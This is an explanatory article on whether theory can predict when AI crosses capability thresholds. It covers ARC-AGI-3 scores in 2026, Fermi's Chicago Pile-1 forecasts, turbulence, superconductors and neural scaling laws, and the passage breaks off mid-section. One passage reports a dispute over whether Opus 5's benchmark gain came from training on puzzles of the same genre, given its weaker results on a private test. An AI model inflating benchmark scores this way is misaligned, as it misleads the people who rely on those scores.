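# Can theory predict when AI will cross a capability threshold?

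## What is a capability threshold, and what would it mean to foresee one?

A capability threshold is a level of some input, such as the amount of computation used to train an AI system, around which systems go from failing at a kind of task to succeeding at it. Thresholds make forecasting hard because scores below one can stay flat for years and give little hint of how systems will perform above it. Some researchers hope that a theory of how these systems learn could let people predict roughly where an ability will appear before anyone has built a system that has it.

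A recent test of AI reasoning, ARC-AGI-3, shows the difficulty on a small scale. The ARC Prize Foundation released it on 25 March 2026. It consists of 135 short turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The foundation kept only games that at least two out of ten members of the public could finish on a first attempt. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, puts the best AI score at release at 0.50%. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores below for the months in between come from a July newsletter by Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

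| Model | When | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | by July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% |

Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The harness used for the 99.9% score keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Only the 62.7% score is meant for comparison with other companies' models.

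Even the scores in the table are only roughly comparable. The foundation changed its scoring rule after launch; under the original rule the best score was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. It also reworded its standard prompt to invite the model to carry notes forward, as shown in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Neither change seems to matter much here, because rescoring moved the top March result by about a tenth of a percentage point, and Opus 4.8 still got 1.5%, apparently with the new prompt.

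In March, a forecaster trying to name the month when some system would pass 50% on ARC-AGI-3 had scores from four leading models, all below 1%, and a trend line through those scores would have stayed near zero. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, stayed low for about five years and then rose quickly. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and Opus 5 scored 90.4% on it sixteen months later. These precedents made it a fair bet that models would eventually do well on ARC-AGI-3 too, but they gave no way to tell whether that would take five months or twenty.

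### The terms

A capability is something a system can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a score on it is only evidence about a capability. ARC-AGI-3 illustrates how far a score can overstate or understate a capability.

For each level, the scoring rule divides the human's number of actions by the system's and squares the result, so a system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 earns 1%. To save money, the foundation stops a run once the system has used five times the typical human's actions on a level. A system could therefore improve considerably, from ten times the human count to six times, without any change in its score on that level.

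A benchmark score can also rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games maintained by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined its rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though the Witness results can't establish what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better logical reasoning. Both explanations are probably partly right.

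A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and its loss is its average error in those predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Researchers have formulas that link loss to training compute, but people mainly want a model that can do things like fix a bug or finish a game, which the field calls downstream tasks.

A discontinuity is a jump far larger than one would expect from the earlier trend in the same measure. This definition requires an earlier trend, so the ARC-AGI-3 case is less clear than it looks. In March there was no trend yet. By late July each new top score was three to five times the previous one, and Astra's doubling is, if anything, slow by comparison, though it could not have kept up that pace because the scale stops at 100%. A system can also cross a threshold without a discontinuity if the trend was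 already heading there.

The last term is emergent ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. According to the survey *Emergence* (2025), models usually do no better than random guessing up to a certain scale, and then do much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

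That consequence is narrower than it may sound. It rules out one method, the ruler laid along a row of chance-level results. Somebody who measured the same small models differently, or who reasoned from what the task demands, might still see the ability coming. (Whether the jumps are real or come from the choice of metric is a separate dispute, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) outlines.)

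### Sudden along which axis?

An ability can appear suddenly during the training of a single model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in a very large number of small steps, and a skill may be missing at one step and present a few thousand steps later. An ability can also appear suddenly with scale, when researchers train a series of models with increasing size or compute and compare the finished models. Wei and colleagues' definition applies to this case. Finally, an ability can appear suddenly in calendar time, when someone tracks the world's best score by date, as in the table above.

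People often infer one of these from another, but the inference can fail. Suppose every model in a series picks up some skill abruptly, the small ones late in training and the large ones early. Each training run shows a jump, but comparing the finished models reveals no size threshold, because they all have the skill. A skill may also require a minimum model size yet develop gradually during the training of every model that is large enough.

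Companies' decisions about how quickly to scale up training affect when AI crosses a threshold. Suppose an ability goes from rare to reliable over a tenfold increase in training compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every six months, the change takes about twenty months, and there is time to watch it happen. If one company instead trains a model with ten times the compute of any before it, the change happens in a single release, even though the compute threshold is the same.

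The history of ARC-AGI-1 is a case where the two axes give different answers. Between 2019 and 2024, the main way to improve a language model was to scale up pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge body of text. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this did very little for scores on ARC-AGI-1, and that models with pretraining alone still did badly in March 2026. Scores improved in late 2024 with a different kind of system, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use extra computation to reason before they answer. Someone with a perfect theory of pretraining would have correctly forecast that pretraining would not change the scores, but would have missed this improvement. The foundation's explanation, that pretraining alone yields only memorised and interpolated patterns, is debatable, but the scores do not depend on it.

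A model's capability can depend on inputs that forecasters haven't plotted. In late July OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with two settings switched on, one that keeps the model's reasoning between moves and one that summarises old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the result as 38.3%, against 7.8% in the official test. That is almost five times the official score, but OpenAI's own account is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which suggests that the two percentages come from different sets of games. The model and its training compute were the same in either case, so a forecast that tracked only training compute would have missed the gain.

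### Four questions inside "when will AI be able to do this?"

The everyday question combines four forecasts: whether a threshold exists, which ability lies beyond it, how sharp it is, and when someone will reach it. A person can know the answer to one without knowing the others.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a clear example of a capability threshold. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. The paper studies a retrieval problem with different levels of difficulty. It claims that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve the problem at each level, and that a transformer with fewer layers cannot solve it however long it is trained. If this is right, there is a threshold at a known number of layers for each level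 of difficulty.

This doesn't tell us when the threshold will be crossed. That depends on when somebody builds a network that deep and whether training finds the solution, since enough layers make a solution possible but don't guarantee it. The result would have been just as true in 1990, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict the year of the crossing.

Forecasts of which ability comes next can be fairly accurate, though they also lack dates. Two months before ARC-AGI-3 launched, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed what a system would need to succeed at it: exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. When Astra did succeed, ARC Prize described a model that worked out the rules of each game, wrote itself compact notes in its own shorthand and used them to plan sequences of moves. Most of the list looks sound in hindsight. Diagnoses of failure have the same limits. In the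 spring, the foundation went through 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found three recurring kinds of mistake, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Engineers can use such a finding to decide what to repair, but not to predict how long the repair will take.

The same reasoning applies to the claim in the launch announcement by ARC Prize (2026) that its earlier benchmarks "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs". The benchmarks did track a breakthrough, since scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose when reasoning models arrived. The designers had identified something that existing models lacked, which is valuable, but the test registered the breakthrough when it happened rather than predicting it.

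The foundation has openly acknowledged that it guessed wrong about sharpness. Before launch, its staff expected that even a system able to finish a game would need many more actions than a person. Under the squared scoring rule, scores would then probably have climbed slowly, as systems first finished games inefficiently and later learned to use fewer actions. ARC Prize now reports "a more binary-like pattern", in which a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a human once it has grasped how a game works. With the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Sharpness matters even to someone with no idea when the change will come, because a gradual change gives warning through weak early successes, while an abrupt one may produce very few of them.

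### Theory, trend and judgement

Forecasts also differ in what they are based on. A prediction from theory starts with an account of how the system works and derives where the change must come, as in the argument about layers. Its great advantage is that it can give warning while every measured score is still zero. But it misses whatever the account leaves out (a theory of pretraining, for example, doesn't cover reasoning at test time), and it gives the threshold in layers or operations rather than directly in months.

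People can extrapolate a trend without explaining why it happens. In July, Alberto did this, half to mock the habit, and predicted that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. The forecast was decent. Astra nearly saturated the test in September on one harness, though it was still well short on the Standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a December report, gives the best Standard score as 81.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but this is weak evidence because the report appeared on a small news site. But Alberto could extrapolate only because GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 7.8%, and in March there was no trend to extend. Extrapolation can predict the later part of a rise, but it is least useful at the very beginning, which may be the part that matters for a sharp threshold.

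Informed people can also forecast by judgement, taking account of anything, including rumours from the laboratories and what happened to earlier benchmarks. On Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, the market *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* stood at 16% with roughly seven months of the year left. One trader put the chance below 1%. In early September ARC Prize announced that Astra had passed human parity in action efficiency, on the more generous harness. That is much stronger evidence against the trader's estimate than against the market's. It does not refute the 16%, since events with that probability happen about one time in six.

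Other forecasters had similar results. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews its author's predictions from mid-January. One of them, about the length of software task that AI systems could complete half the time, looked clearly too conservative by early March. To the author's credit, the predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong. But when a judgement fails, it is often hard to tell which part was at fault, whereas a failed theory at least has assumptions that can be checked.

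A dated forecast nearly always needs more than one of these. Suppose a theorist proved that some ability requires a hundred times more training compute than any model has had so far. To turn that into a year, she would have to extrapolate the growth of training budgets and judge whether companies will keep paying for it. An error in either could easily make the date badly wrong, however precise the proof is.

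## When has theory located a threshold before it was reached?

The best-documented case comes from nuclear physics. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worked out that a large enough mass of the right element would sustain a chain reaction, but his insight gave no date for achieving one. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked layers of uranium and graphite until the pile sustained a reaction. Several layers before the end, Fermi could calculate which layer would start the reaction. He could predict the date to within about a day, but only in the last two weeks.

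### An idea without an element

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, warned in a talk in Leicester that hopes of drawing power from the artificial transformation of atoms were "the merest moonshine", according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in the journal *Nature*. He accepted that the energy was there. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes him as afraid that somebody would release it before people had learned to live in peace. He was probably thinking of the method then in use, firing charged particles at a target. Nearly all the particles missed the nuclei, so the apparatus used far more energy than the few hits released. Rutherford was right about this method. But a biography also quotes him as believing that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercial scale, a judgment that covered methods nobody had thought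 of yet.

Szilard read about the talk in a newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), he recalled that the answer came to him as he crossed a London street. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split nucleus could split two more, and the reaction would keep going without an accelerator. The mass had to be large because neutrons escape through the surface, and as a lump grows, the volume in which neutrons are released increases faster than the surface. Szilard dictated these memories around 1960, so they may not be accurate, but a patent application he filed in the spring of 1934 already describes the chain reaction and its critical size.

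Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He then wanted to hire somebody to test all ninety-two elements one by one, but the physicists he approached weren't enthusiastic. In 1938 he tested indium, which also failed. He had assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and on 21 December he wrote to ask that it be withdrawn because he couldn't make the process work.

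That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium breaks apart when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter by telegram. The 1934 application had even mentioned uranium as an unstable element. Szilard understood this threshold better than anyone, but when he gave up on it, he had no way to predict from his theory that others were about to find the reaction he needed.

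### Fermi's ten per cent

After the discovery of fission, physicists did not know whether a splitting uranium nucleus emits enough spare neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi, by then at Columbia University, had thought of this possibility independently of Szilard. Szilard wanted physicists to keep the matter secret and sent a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. Rabi pressed him for a number, and Fermi said ten per cent, which Rabi said was not remote if they might die of it.

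The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has used this story to argue that leading experts can misjudge an event they are about to cause. The story comes from Szilard, who was on the other side of the argument and told it two decades later. His wording also leaves it unclear whether the ten per cent applied to the neutrons or to a working chain reaction. The forecast was not obviously bad, because nobody had yet looked for the neutrons and most elements people had tried had not worked.

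Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939, after a single afternoon's work, he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons released by fission. Fermi's group and a French team found them too. OSTI, the technical information office of the US Department of Energy, gives the result as about two neutrons released for each one absorbed.

A chain reaction needs only one of the two neutrons from each fission to split another nucleus, but many neutrons escape or are absorbed by impurities or the uranium itself without causing fission. That summer Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson measured more neutrons coming out of a mixture of uranium and water than the uranium absorbed, and they were inclined to think the mixture would sustain a reaction. George Placzek, a visitor, pointed out that they were mistaken because water absorbs neutrons too, and with less water the uranium would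 capture more neutrons without splitting. Szilard turned to graphite instead. Fermi's doubts about a bomb lasted about two more years, according to *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002). In July 1941 nobody knew yet whether a chain reaction was achievable, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982).

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the development of nuclear weapons to separate knowing that a technology is coming from knowing when. Szilard helped warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have said that the first one would be ready for testing in six years. This is correct about 1939, but it would be wrong about the last week of November 1942, when Fermi had a measurement he could use to predict when his reactor would sustain a chain reaction.

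### Why the threshold sits at one

The number is the multiplication factor, k. It is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Suppose a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons. If k is 0.9, the next generations have 900, 810 and 729, and the reaction dies out. If k is 1.1, they have 1,100, 1,210 and 1,331, and it grows until something stops it. After n generations the original number has been multiplied by kⁿ, which shrinks towards zero for any k below 1 and grows without limit for any k above it. Nothing about an individual atom changes at k = 1. (Alan Turing borrowed the picture in 1950, when he compared minds with an atomic pile.)

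A pile below the threshold is never completely quiet, because uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously. Call this trickle S neutrons per generation. Each batch leaves descendants, so the total at any moment is

S + Sk + Sk² + Sk³ + … = S/(1 − k).

At k = 0.9 the total is ten times the trickle, at 0.99 a hundred times and at 0.999 a thousand times. Somebody watching only the count would see it rise faster and faster but couldn't tell where it would run away. But one divided by the count is proportional to 1 − k, so it falls to zero exactly at the threshold. A person who knows the theory can plot this reciprocal while the pile is still safe and extrapolate to the point where it reaches zero.

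The theory also gives a size. Let k∞ be the value of k in an endlessly large lattice of uranium and graphite, where no neutron can escape. For a sphere, the critical radius is roughly

R = πM/√(k∞ − 1),

where M measures how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. Fermi's group measured k∞ in small stacks that were far from critical. Atomic Archive's copy of *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, gives 1.07 for the lattice with uranium metal and 1.03 to 1.04 for the two main lattices with uranium oxide. All three are so close to 1 that small errors matter.

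### Counting down to layer 56

While the team was building Chicago Pile-1, somebody placed a piece of indium foil near the centre of the stack every night. Neutrons made the foil radioactive, and in the morning the physicists measured its activity, A. Even if k∞, the average number of neutrons each neutron would produce in an infinitely large pile, were exactly 1, A would grow in proportion to the square of the stack's effective radius, R. Fermi therefore tracked R²/A, which would stay constant in that case but fall towards zero if the pile was approaching a self-sustaining chain reaction.

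The readings below come from Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952). The last column, calculated from those readings, gives the layer at which R²/A would reach zero on a straight line through that row's reading and the one above it.

| Layers built | A (counts per minute) | R²/A | Straight-line forecast of the critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
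| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 55 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

A straight line drawn when the pile was half built would have put the threshold seven layers too low. The error shrank as the pile grew, and it was a safe one because it would have made the crew careful too early. Fermi's curve put the threshold at about layer 56. Well before that, the crew inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and removed them once a day to check how close the pile was to the threshold. They stopped at layer 57, where k was about 1.0006 with all the cadmium removed. The crew had added three or four layers a day from 16 November to 1 December, so a forecast in layers could be converted into days.

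The pile went critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for, but those estimates were deliberately generous. Fermi later worked out what the measurements on small stacks implied for the mixture of materials he had actually used. With those values, the formula gives a critical radius of about 367 centimetres, compared with the 355 he found. An error of three or four thousandths in k∞ accounts for the whole difference. This is an impressive result for theory, but it relied on new inputs that nobody could have supplied in 1939, because graphite and uranium of the necessary purity did not yet exist in quantity.

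On the afternoon of 2 December the crew drew out the last control rod in steps. After each step but the last, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Atomic Archive's *Time Out for Lunch* reports that after ordering the last step, Fermi told Arthur Compton, the head of the project, "The trace will climb and continue to climb." The count kept climbing as he predicted, and the pile reached about half a watt before the safety rods went in.

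The pile also responded more and more slowly to any change as it neared the threshold, which was a second warning. When a rod was one centimetre from its critical position, Fermi found a response time of about four hours. Many systems slow down like this near a tipping point, so an observer can sometimes tell that a threshold is close without knowing much about what lies beyond it.

### What the pile had and other cases lack

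Fermi could locate the threshold because he had a control variable, an equation and a signal. The control variable was k, which the crew raised in practice by making the pile larger. The equation set the critical value of k at 1 and related k to the pile's size and materials. The signal was R²/A, which the crew could measure below the threshold and which would be zero when they reached it. In 1934 Szilard had the variable and the outline of the equation, but he lacked the numbers to put into it. He also hadn't identified an element that could sustain a chain reaction, so he had nothing to measure.

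A correct equation can still omit a factor that matters. In September 1944 the first large plutonium-producing reactor started up at Hanford, in Washington State. It ran for some hours, lost power and shut down, then recovered and repeated the cycle. The cause was xenon-135, which forms as iodine-135, a fission product, decays over several hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extraordinarily well, and the working calculation for the reactor had no term for it, although its buildup was enough to push k below 1.

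Chicago Pile-1 could not have revealed the problem. Its strongest run that December reached about 200 watts and lasted some 45 minutes, while the Hanford reactor was designed for 250 million watts. Xenon hardly matters at low power, so every measurement on the small pile agreed with a theory that would fail on the large one. The project recovered because engineers at Du Pont, the company that built the reactor, had distrusted the physicists' calculation and insisted on about 2,000 fuel channels instead of about 1,500. Loading the extra channels raised k enough to overcome the xenon, which the engineers had not foreseen.

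Flow through a pipe is nearly the opposite case. The control variable, known since Osborne Reynolds's experiments of 1883, is the Reynolds number: the flow's speed times the pipe's diameter, divided by the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its density. The equations of fluid motion are older still, and nobody seriously suspects that they omit anything important here. Yet the standard way of finding a threshold from them gives no useful answer. A theorist adds a tiny disturbance to the smooth flow and calculates whether it grows. In a pipe it dies away at every speed anyone has checked, so by this calculation the flow should never become turbulent. Flow in real pipes does become turbulent, because real disturbances are larger than the calculation assumes.

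Kerstin Avila and colleagues settled the number in *The Onset of Turbulence in Pipe Flow* (2011). Around the transition, turbulence comes in separate patches, called puffs, which can die out or split to produce another. The researchers measured the average time before a puff dies out and before it splits, at a range of Reynolds numbers. As the number rises, puffs take longer to die out and less time to split. The two times are equal at about 2,040, and above that turbulence spreads faster than it decays. For water in a pipe one centimetre wide, a Reynolds number of 2,040 corresponds to a speed of about 20 centimetres per second.

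As with neutrons in a chain reaction, the threshold is the point where each puff on average just replaces itself. Researchers took well over a century to find that puffs were the right thing to count. They had the exact equations but still needed measurements to locate the threshold, and the most natural calculation with those equations would have led a forecaster to predict that no threshold existed.

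Theory has both failed and succeeded in the study of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance below a critical temperature. In the standard theory, from 1957, this happens because vibrations in the crystal bind electrons into pairs. By the mid-1980s the highest known critical temperature was 23 kelvin, and many theorists doubted that it could go much above 30. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM in Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at around 30 kelvin in a copper oxide, a kind of material in which few people were looking for it. Within a year another group found that a related compound was superconducting at 93 kelvin. Physicists still don't agree on how these copper oxides, called cuprates, superconduct.

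In 2014 Defang Duan and colleagues calculated that a hydrogen-rich form of hydrogen sulphide, under about two million atmospheres of pressure, would become superconducting when cooled to between 191 and 204 kelvin. In 2015 Mikhail Eremets's group reported measuring the transition at 203 kelvin in compressed hydrogen sulphide. The calculation started from the arrangement of the atoms rather than measurements of a weaker version of the effect. The standard theory of superconductivity applied because atomic vibrations pair the electrons, as in ordinary superconductors.

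The success with hydrogen sulphide is therefore no evidence that theorists could foresee another discovery like the cuprates. Their calculations are reliable for a mechanism they already understand, but can't show that a material might work in a different way. Rutherford made a similar mistake when he assumed that what was true of the reactions he knew was true of all reactions.

### Putting the conditions to AI

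For AI, each condition needs a form in which evidence could show that it fails.

A proposed control variable is incomplete if two systems can have the same value but only one can do the task. Training compute appears incomplete in this way, since GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on ARC-AGI-3 after only a change of settings. The number of graphite layers would also be incomplete if one crew used dirty graphite, and physicists dealt with that by working with k, which combines size, purity and shape. A variable for AI may likewise have to combine training with the computation a model uses while answering.

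A theory locates a threshold in advance only if its equation gives the critical value, with a margin of error, before any system has reached it. The equation must calculate that value from something other than the scores it is meant to predict, which rules out a curve fitted to past results after the jump, however close the fit. The claimed minimum number of layers a transformer needs for a given retrieval problem has the right form, but it applies only to that artificial problem.

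The signal must come from systems that still fail at the task, and the forecaster must know in advance what value it will have at the threshold. A forecaster can test a signal by hiding the more capable half of a series of models, forecasting the threshold from the rest, and then revealing the hidden models one at a time. The forecasts should converge, as they did for Chicago Pile-1 between layers 36 and 54. The ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026 could not have passed this test, because they showed no steady trend towards any value.

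A forecast may not need a control variable, an equation and a signal. Duan and colleagues didn't need a signal because their equation was good enough, and Avila and colleagues located the onset of turbulence by measurement when nobody could derive it. But neither group could have said where the threshold was without a control variable. The Hanford reactor failed because of an effect that small-scale measurements couldn't detect. Anyone forecasting from small models to much larger ones therefore has good reason to want both the equation and the signal, and a margin for whatever both miss.

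## How far does scaling theory reach from compute to capability?

For language models, the closest thing to Fermi's equation is a scaling law, a fitted formula for predicting a model's loss from its size, training data or training compute. Companies use these formulas to plan large training runs. But to locate a capability threshold, a forecaster has to predict loss from compute, a task score from loss, and a real-world effect from that score. Scaling laws cover only the first step.

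### From compute to loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain and right every time. At a loss of 1.94, it typically gives the right token a probability of about one in seven.

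Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. They fitted one formula for each resource that might be holding a model back:

L = (N₀/N)^0.076

L = (D₀/D)^0.095

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions), D the number of tokens in the training data, and C the training compute, assuming the developer splits it optimally between model size and data. The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ set the scale, but their values have no deeper meaning because they depend on how the text is split into tokens. The exponents matter more. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion.

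That regularity makes the curve easy to extend. But a power law has the same form at every scale, so these formulas have no equivalent of k = 1, the point at which a nuclear pile's behaviour changes. They don't identify a value of C at which a model would start to do something new.

Kaplan and colleagues' formulas would let the loss fall all the way to zero, though they noted that it must flatten out before then. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

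L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives its loss as follows:

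- Size: 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4/4,870 ≈ 0.083.
- Data: 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7/2,520 ≈ 0.163.
- Total: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Most of that number is the irreducible floor. Even with unlimited spending on a bigger model and more training text, it would fall by only about 0.25.

### Good fits that disagree

Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation at the upper end of their trends, some of which spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. But their advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data was wrong. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and tokens should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2.

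Part of the error came from the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the steps a model takes as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends there, so short training looked less effective than it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly attributes the error in the 2020 advice to extrapolating from the early part of training.

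Chinchilla was trained with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher. A forecaster who knew only the two models' training compute would have expected them to score the same.

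Developers have since deliberately moved away from the split of compute between parameters and tokens that minimizes loss, because small models are cheaper to run. LLaMA-3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so LLaMA-3 8B used roughly a fifth more compute than Chinchilla. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for it, slightly higher than Chinchilla's (ignoring differences in the training text).

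The fitted numbers have also had to be corrected. Without the original data, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the positions and colours of the dots off a published chart. The published formula fitted those dots badly, and its error bars were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Rounding explained part of the misfit. The rest arose because the fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed.

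*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) provides a third set of values, from refitting 217 of the smaller runs. The refit was done to check some fitting software, so it should not be treated as a rival law, but it indicates how much the values can change. The last three columns below are calculated from each fit.

| Fit | Floor E | α | β | Loss for Chinchilla | Part above the floor | Compute needed to halve that part |
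|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 0.25 | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.97 | 0.16 | about 49 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.91 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 2.02 | 0.12 | about 33 times |

The predicted losses lie within about 4% of each other, but the estimates of how much further loss can fall differ by a factor of two. Researchers can't observe the loss floor directly, so they have to infer it from how the curve bends, and the runs behind these fits were all far smaller than Chinchilla.

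Hoffmann and colleagues' procedure is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). It was designed for choosing between a larger model and more data, and it may be better at that than at forecasting. In a test reported in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the loss of larger ones. The predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in compute widened. The researchers were proposing a competing formula, so they had an interest in the result. But Fermi's measurements passed the same test, and his forecasts improved as the pile grew.

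### Why should it be a power law?

We can't tell from a curve fitted to past runs how far the trend will continue, but a theory might predict this if it could derive the exponents from something other than the losses.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the problem of approximating a smooth surface with small flat tiles. Covering a square with tiles of half the side length takes four times as many tiles, and in d dimensions it takes 2^d times as many. If each of a model's N parameters provides one tile, the side length shrinks as N^(−1/d). The gap between a flat tile and the curved surface is proportional to the square of the side length, and the loss is proportional to the square of the gap, so the loss should fall as N^(−4/d).

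Here d is the number of independent ways the data vary, as the network represents them. It can be much smaller than the raw number of pixels or words. When d is large, progress is slow and stays smooth for a long stretch, because even a modest gain in resolution takes an enormous increase in size.

The theory did well when the researchers controlled d. They generated data with random networks that had between 2 and 19 inputs, trained other networks to imitate them, and found exponents close to 4/d. The theory fit language less well. The observed exponent of 0.076 corresponds to about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90 in GPT-type models, a gap they call "quite far from equality". With 90 dimensions, the exponent would be 0.044, and halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 6 million times as many parameters, compared with about 9,000 times as many at the observed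 exponent.

This does not refute the theory, because Sharma and Kaplan present 4/d as a lower limit. Real data have structure that makes them easier to learn than an arbitrary surface. But the limit is too loose to be of much use to a forecaster.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the tile picture to cover the amount of data as well as model size, and distinguished two kinds of scaling. In variance-limited scaling, a developer keeps adding data to a model of fixed size, or keeps enlarging a model trained on a fixed amount of data. The loss then approaches a limit in a way that follows from the limit's existence. The tile picture applies to resolution-limited scaling, where one resource grows and the other is so plentiful that it doesn't affect the loss. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts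 at least three competing explanations of resolution-limited scaling.

Another account is based on how a network stores information. A three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles to each other. A language model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. It can do so by letting directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, but the overlap causes some interference between concepts. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) built a small artificial model in which they could adjust this overlap.

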